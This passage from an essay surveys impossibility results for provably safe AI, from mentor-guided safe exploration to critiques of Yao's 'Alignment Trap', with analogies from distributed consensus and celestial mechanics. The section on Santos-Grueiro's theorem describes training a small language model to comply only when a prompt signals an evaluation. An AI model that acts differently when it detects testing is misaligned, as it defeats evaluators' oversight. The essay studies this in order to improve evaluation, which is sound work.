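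Their own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, perhaps a human. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over to the mentor falls to zero. People must be able to trust the mentor not to do anything disastrous. Cohen and colleagues prefer this to having a human veto dangerous actions, because a human may avoid some dangerous plans only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one.

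Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved two related results in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In general, an agent either asks its mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, an agent can learn to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

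*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains why that standard is demanding. In ordinary learning theory, an algorithm that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds and 10,000 in 100 million is doing well, because its average number of mistakes per round is falling. When a mistake can't be undone, the expected number of mistakes over the whole run has to approach zero as the run gets longer. Even then, the guarantee is only relative to the mentor, and a mentor who doesn't know which door is fatal can't help.

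### Systems that pass the same tests

Engineers face a similar problem when they choose between two systems that behave identically in every test. Suppose two agents are tested on crossing a grid that contains lava and a bridge. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. One agent always avoids the lava. The other avoids it when plenty of guardrails are in view and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Both pass every test, but in real use the guardrails are there only half the time.

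*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses this example to illustrate a theorem. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour only in a finite set of situations, that the systems can respond to clues that they are being tested, and that two systems exist that behave identically in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. It follows that no test of this kind can show which of the two systems the evaluator has.

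The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro says the theorem isn't meant as a universal impossibility result. He showed that such systems are easy to make by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit.

The theorem is more useful as a guide for evaluators, who could remove the clues that distinguish tests from real use. Suppose that half of all situations are tests, and that the best possible guess about whether a situation is a test, using everything the system observes, is right only 55% of the time. Then no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in real use than in tests. Santos-Grueiro proves a general bound of this kind, based on how much information the clues carry. But a 10-point gap is large for an action that must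 never happen, since an action that never occurs in tests could still occur in up to 10% of real situations.

Evaluators could also look inside the system, but verification tools can't yet handle large language models. Santos-Grueiro notes that researchers don't yet know how to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than to a habit that holds only during tests.

### How strong are the other impossibility results?

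Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey covers more than 40 limits that might apply to AI, which they sort into five kinds:

- limits on deduction, such as the halting problem
- limits on telling apart systems that produce the same data, as with the two agents on the grid
- limits on drawing general conclusions from a finite amount of experience
- trade-offs, such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions
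- problems that would take too long to solve

They conclude that limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. That conclusion is too strong if it covers guarantees about particular systems, because Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program.

Brcic and Yampolskiy are more careful about individual results, and mark several as unproven or as dependent on special conditions. One is an argument that people can't control a superior intelligence, which relies on orders that contradict themselves, such as "disobey this order". They point out that the same proof would apply to anyone who tried to control another human being, or even themselves. Another result is that an agent can't always detect when its reward signal has been corrupted, for instance by a faulty sensor. But under some simplifying assumptions, it can avoid the problem if it has enough ways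 to cross-check the signal.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much bolder claim that five mathematical arguments confirm that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Most of the arguments don't work, and Yao later writes in the paper that it is "not a declaration of impossibility".

The first is that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume, just as a line has zero area, even if "safe" allows some margin for error. A tiny network is a counterexample. Let its output be ReLU(wx + b), where the input x is between 0 and 1, and call any output above 1 unsafe. If w and b are both between −0.4 and 0.4, the output is never more than 0.8. These safe settings fill a square, which has positive area, and the network stays safe even if x is off by 0.1. Yao's proof also assumes that the safety margin changes continuously with the parameters. This implies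 that a network with a positive safety margin stays safe under small enough parameter changes, but Yao claims the opposite.

Yao's own experiment also contradicts the idea. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 186 (0.372%) had at most a 1% probability of causing harm. If such policies had zero volume, the expected number would be zero. Yao claims that the zero-volume result extends to every level of allowed error, but the proof assumes that any policy meeting a loose standard also meets a stricter one.

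Yao then argues that training will almost never reach the safe settings because they are so thin. Yao assumes this thinness as an axiom, and also assumes that training paths miss thin sets. But training is directed, so it can reach a thin set, just as a marble released in a bowl ends up at the lowest point even though a point has no area.

Yao also calculates that safe behaviour is astronomically rare, but the calculation assumes that exactly one possible behaviour is safe. A chatbot asked for a soup recipe has many harmless answers. In any case, rarity among random choices proves little about systems that people design. Almost no random string of characters is a working sorting program, yet programmers routinely write sorting programs.

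One of Yao's theorems is sound. It shows that checking whether a policy is ever unsafe is, in the worst case, a problem for which nobody knows a fast method. Katz and colleagues proved a similar result about ReLU networks. Yao's theorem still applies if people allow an error rate below one in 2ᵐ, where m is the number of yes-or-no values in the policy's input.

A standard of one error in a billion is strict enough for the theorem to apply only when m is 29 or less. There are then at most 540 million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Yao concludes that this standard is out of reach for any sufficiently complex system, which is backwards, because the theorem no longer covers the standard once m reaches 30.

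Yao is right that worst cases matter more when a capable AI may be searching for them. The paper's central argument is that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules of good behaviour, but would need such a list to train a system to be safe. That is fair for a requirement like "harm nobody", but not for one like the thermostat's, where one pair of limits covers infinitely many temperatures without a list.

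### When researchers got round an impossibility theorem

Optimists can point to fields in which an impossibility theorem led to better guarantees. Suppose a bank keeps its records on five computers, which must all agree on whether to accept a payment. Messages between them can take any length of time, and one computer may crash. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published a proof that, under these conditions, no deterministic method can guarantee both that the computers never disagree and that they eventually decide.

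The problem is hard because the computers can't tell a crashed computer from one whose messages are slow. If all five start with the same vote, "yes" or "no", they must decide on that vote. So if we start with all "no" and switch the starting votes to "yes" one computer at a time, the decision must change at some point. If the votes alone always determined the decision, switching one computer's vote would reverse it. But if that computer crashed before sending anything, the others couldn't know its vote and would have to decide the same way in both cases. So for some set of starting votes, the decision also depends on timing and crashes. Fischer and colleagues then showed that unlucky delays can prevent the computers from ever deciding.

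In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer published methods for networks that are partially synchronous. In one version of their model, messages can be delayed for any length of time at first, but after some unknown moment they all arrive within a time limit. Many such methods require a majority of the computers to approve each decision. Any two majorities, such as two groups of three out of five computers, have a member in common, and this lets the computers avoid conflicting decisions however late the messages are. They may still have to wait while the network is slow. Modern databases use methods of this kind.

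Michael Ben-Or had found another way around the problem in 1983 by letting the computers toss coins. They then reach a decision with probability 1, without any assumption about delays. Randomness makes a guarantee easier to get here, as it does with quicksort.

Astronomers had to change what they were trying to prove. In 1890 Henri Poincaré showed that three bodies attracting one another by gravity, such as the Sun, Jupiter and an asteroid, lack the extra conserved quantities that mathematicians had hoped would give a general solution. Karl Sundman did find a solution in 1912, as an infinite series, but it converges too slowly to be useful.

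In 1954 Andrey Kolmogorov announced a different sort of theorem, which Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser developed in the early 1960s into what is now called KAM theory. It starts with a system that mathematicians can solve, such as planets that orbit the Sun without affecting one another, and adds a disturbance. If the disturbance is weak enough, most of the regular motions survive with only a slight change of shape. The vulnerable motions have periods close to a simple ratio. For example, if an asteroid orbits the Sun exactly three times for each orbit of Jupiter, Jupiter's pull on it is always strongest at the same places, so the effects can build up.

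The first proofs applied only to disturbances far weaker than Jupiter's. In 2007 Alessandra Celletti and Luigi Chierchia published a computer-assisted proof for the asteroid Victoria that used a realistic mass for Jupiter, though in a simplified model where everything moves in one plane. Nobody has proved that the real solar system is stable, and it may not be. In about 1% of the simulations that Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published in 2009, Mercury's orbit became dangerously elongated within five billion years.

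### Assumptions nobody can check

In both fields, researchers learned from the impossibility theorem what to change. For the bank's computers it was an assumption about the network, and for the planets it was the demand for a formula that covers every orbit. Sometimes, though, no change helps. Some critics compare provably safe AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, which the conservation of energy rules out whatever its design. But neither Yao nor Landgrebe and Smith have found a law that rules out provably safe AGI in this way. Nobody could prove that every guarantee about an AGI is impossible, since the proof about the daily spending limit would cover an AGI too. An impossibility theorem would have to be about particular requirements, as the two-door argument is.

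The precedents are less encouraging about open environments, because the replacement assumptions there are harder to check and more dangerous to get wrong:

| Obstacle | New assumption | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| A crashed computer looks like a slow one | Messages eventually arrive within a time limit | The computers may wait for ever but never disagree |
| Nothing shows which door is fatal | A mentor knows | The agent may be destroyed |
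| A safe and an unsafe system behave alike in every test | The system can't tell a test from real use | An unsafe system may pass |

Engineers can measure how long messages take. Even if their measurements are wrong, the computers still never disagree, because that part of the proof doesn't use the time limit. Designers of other systems can do the same by making safety depend only on assumptions they trust, even if usefulness depends on doubtful ones. The robot on the loading dock follows this approach if it stops whenever it isn't sure where the edge is. But the approach only works if stopping is safe and the system can recognise when it faces a dangerous choice.

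The assumption that a mistake can be undone is especially hard to check, because the obvious test is to make the mistake. Sometimes people can rely on what they already know from elsewhere instead of running that test. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely, so they used pessimistic assumptions to calculate that such a fire would lose energy faster than it produced it.

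Nine years later, American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Laboratory measurements could have exposed the error, but only if somebody had questioned the assumption.
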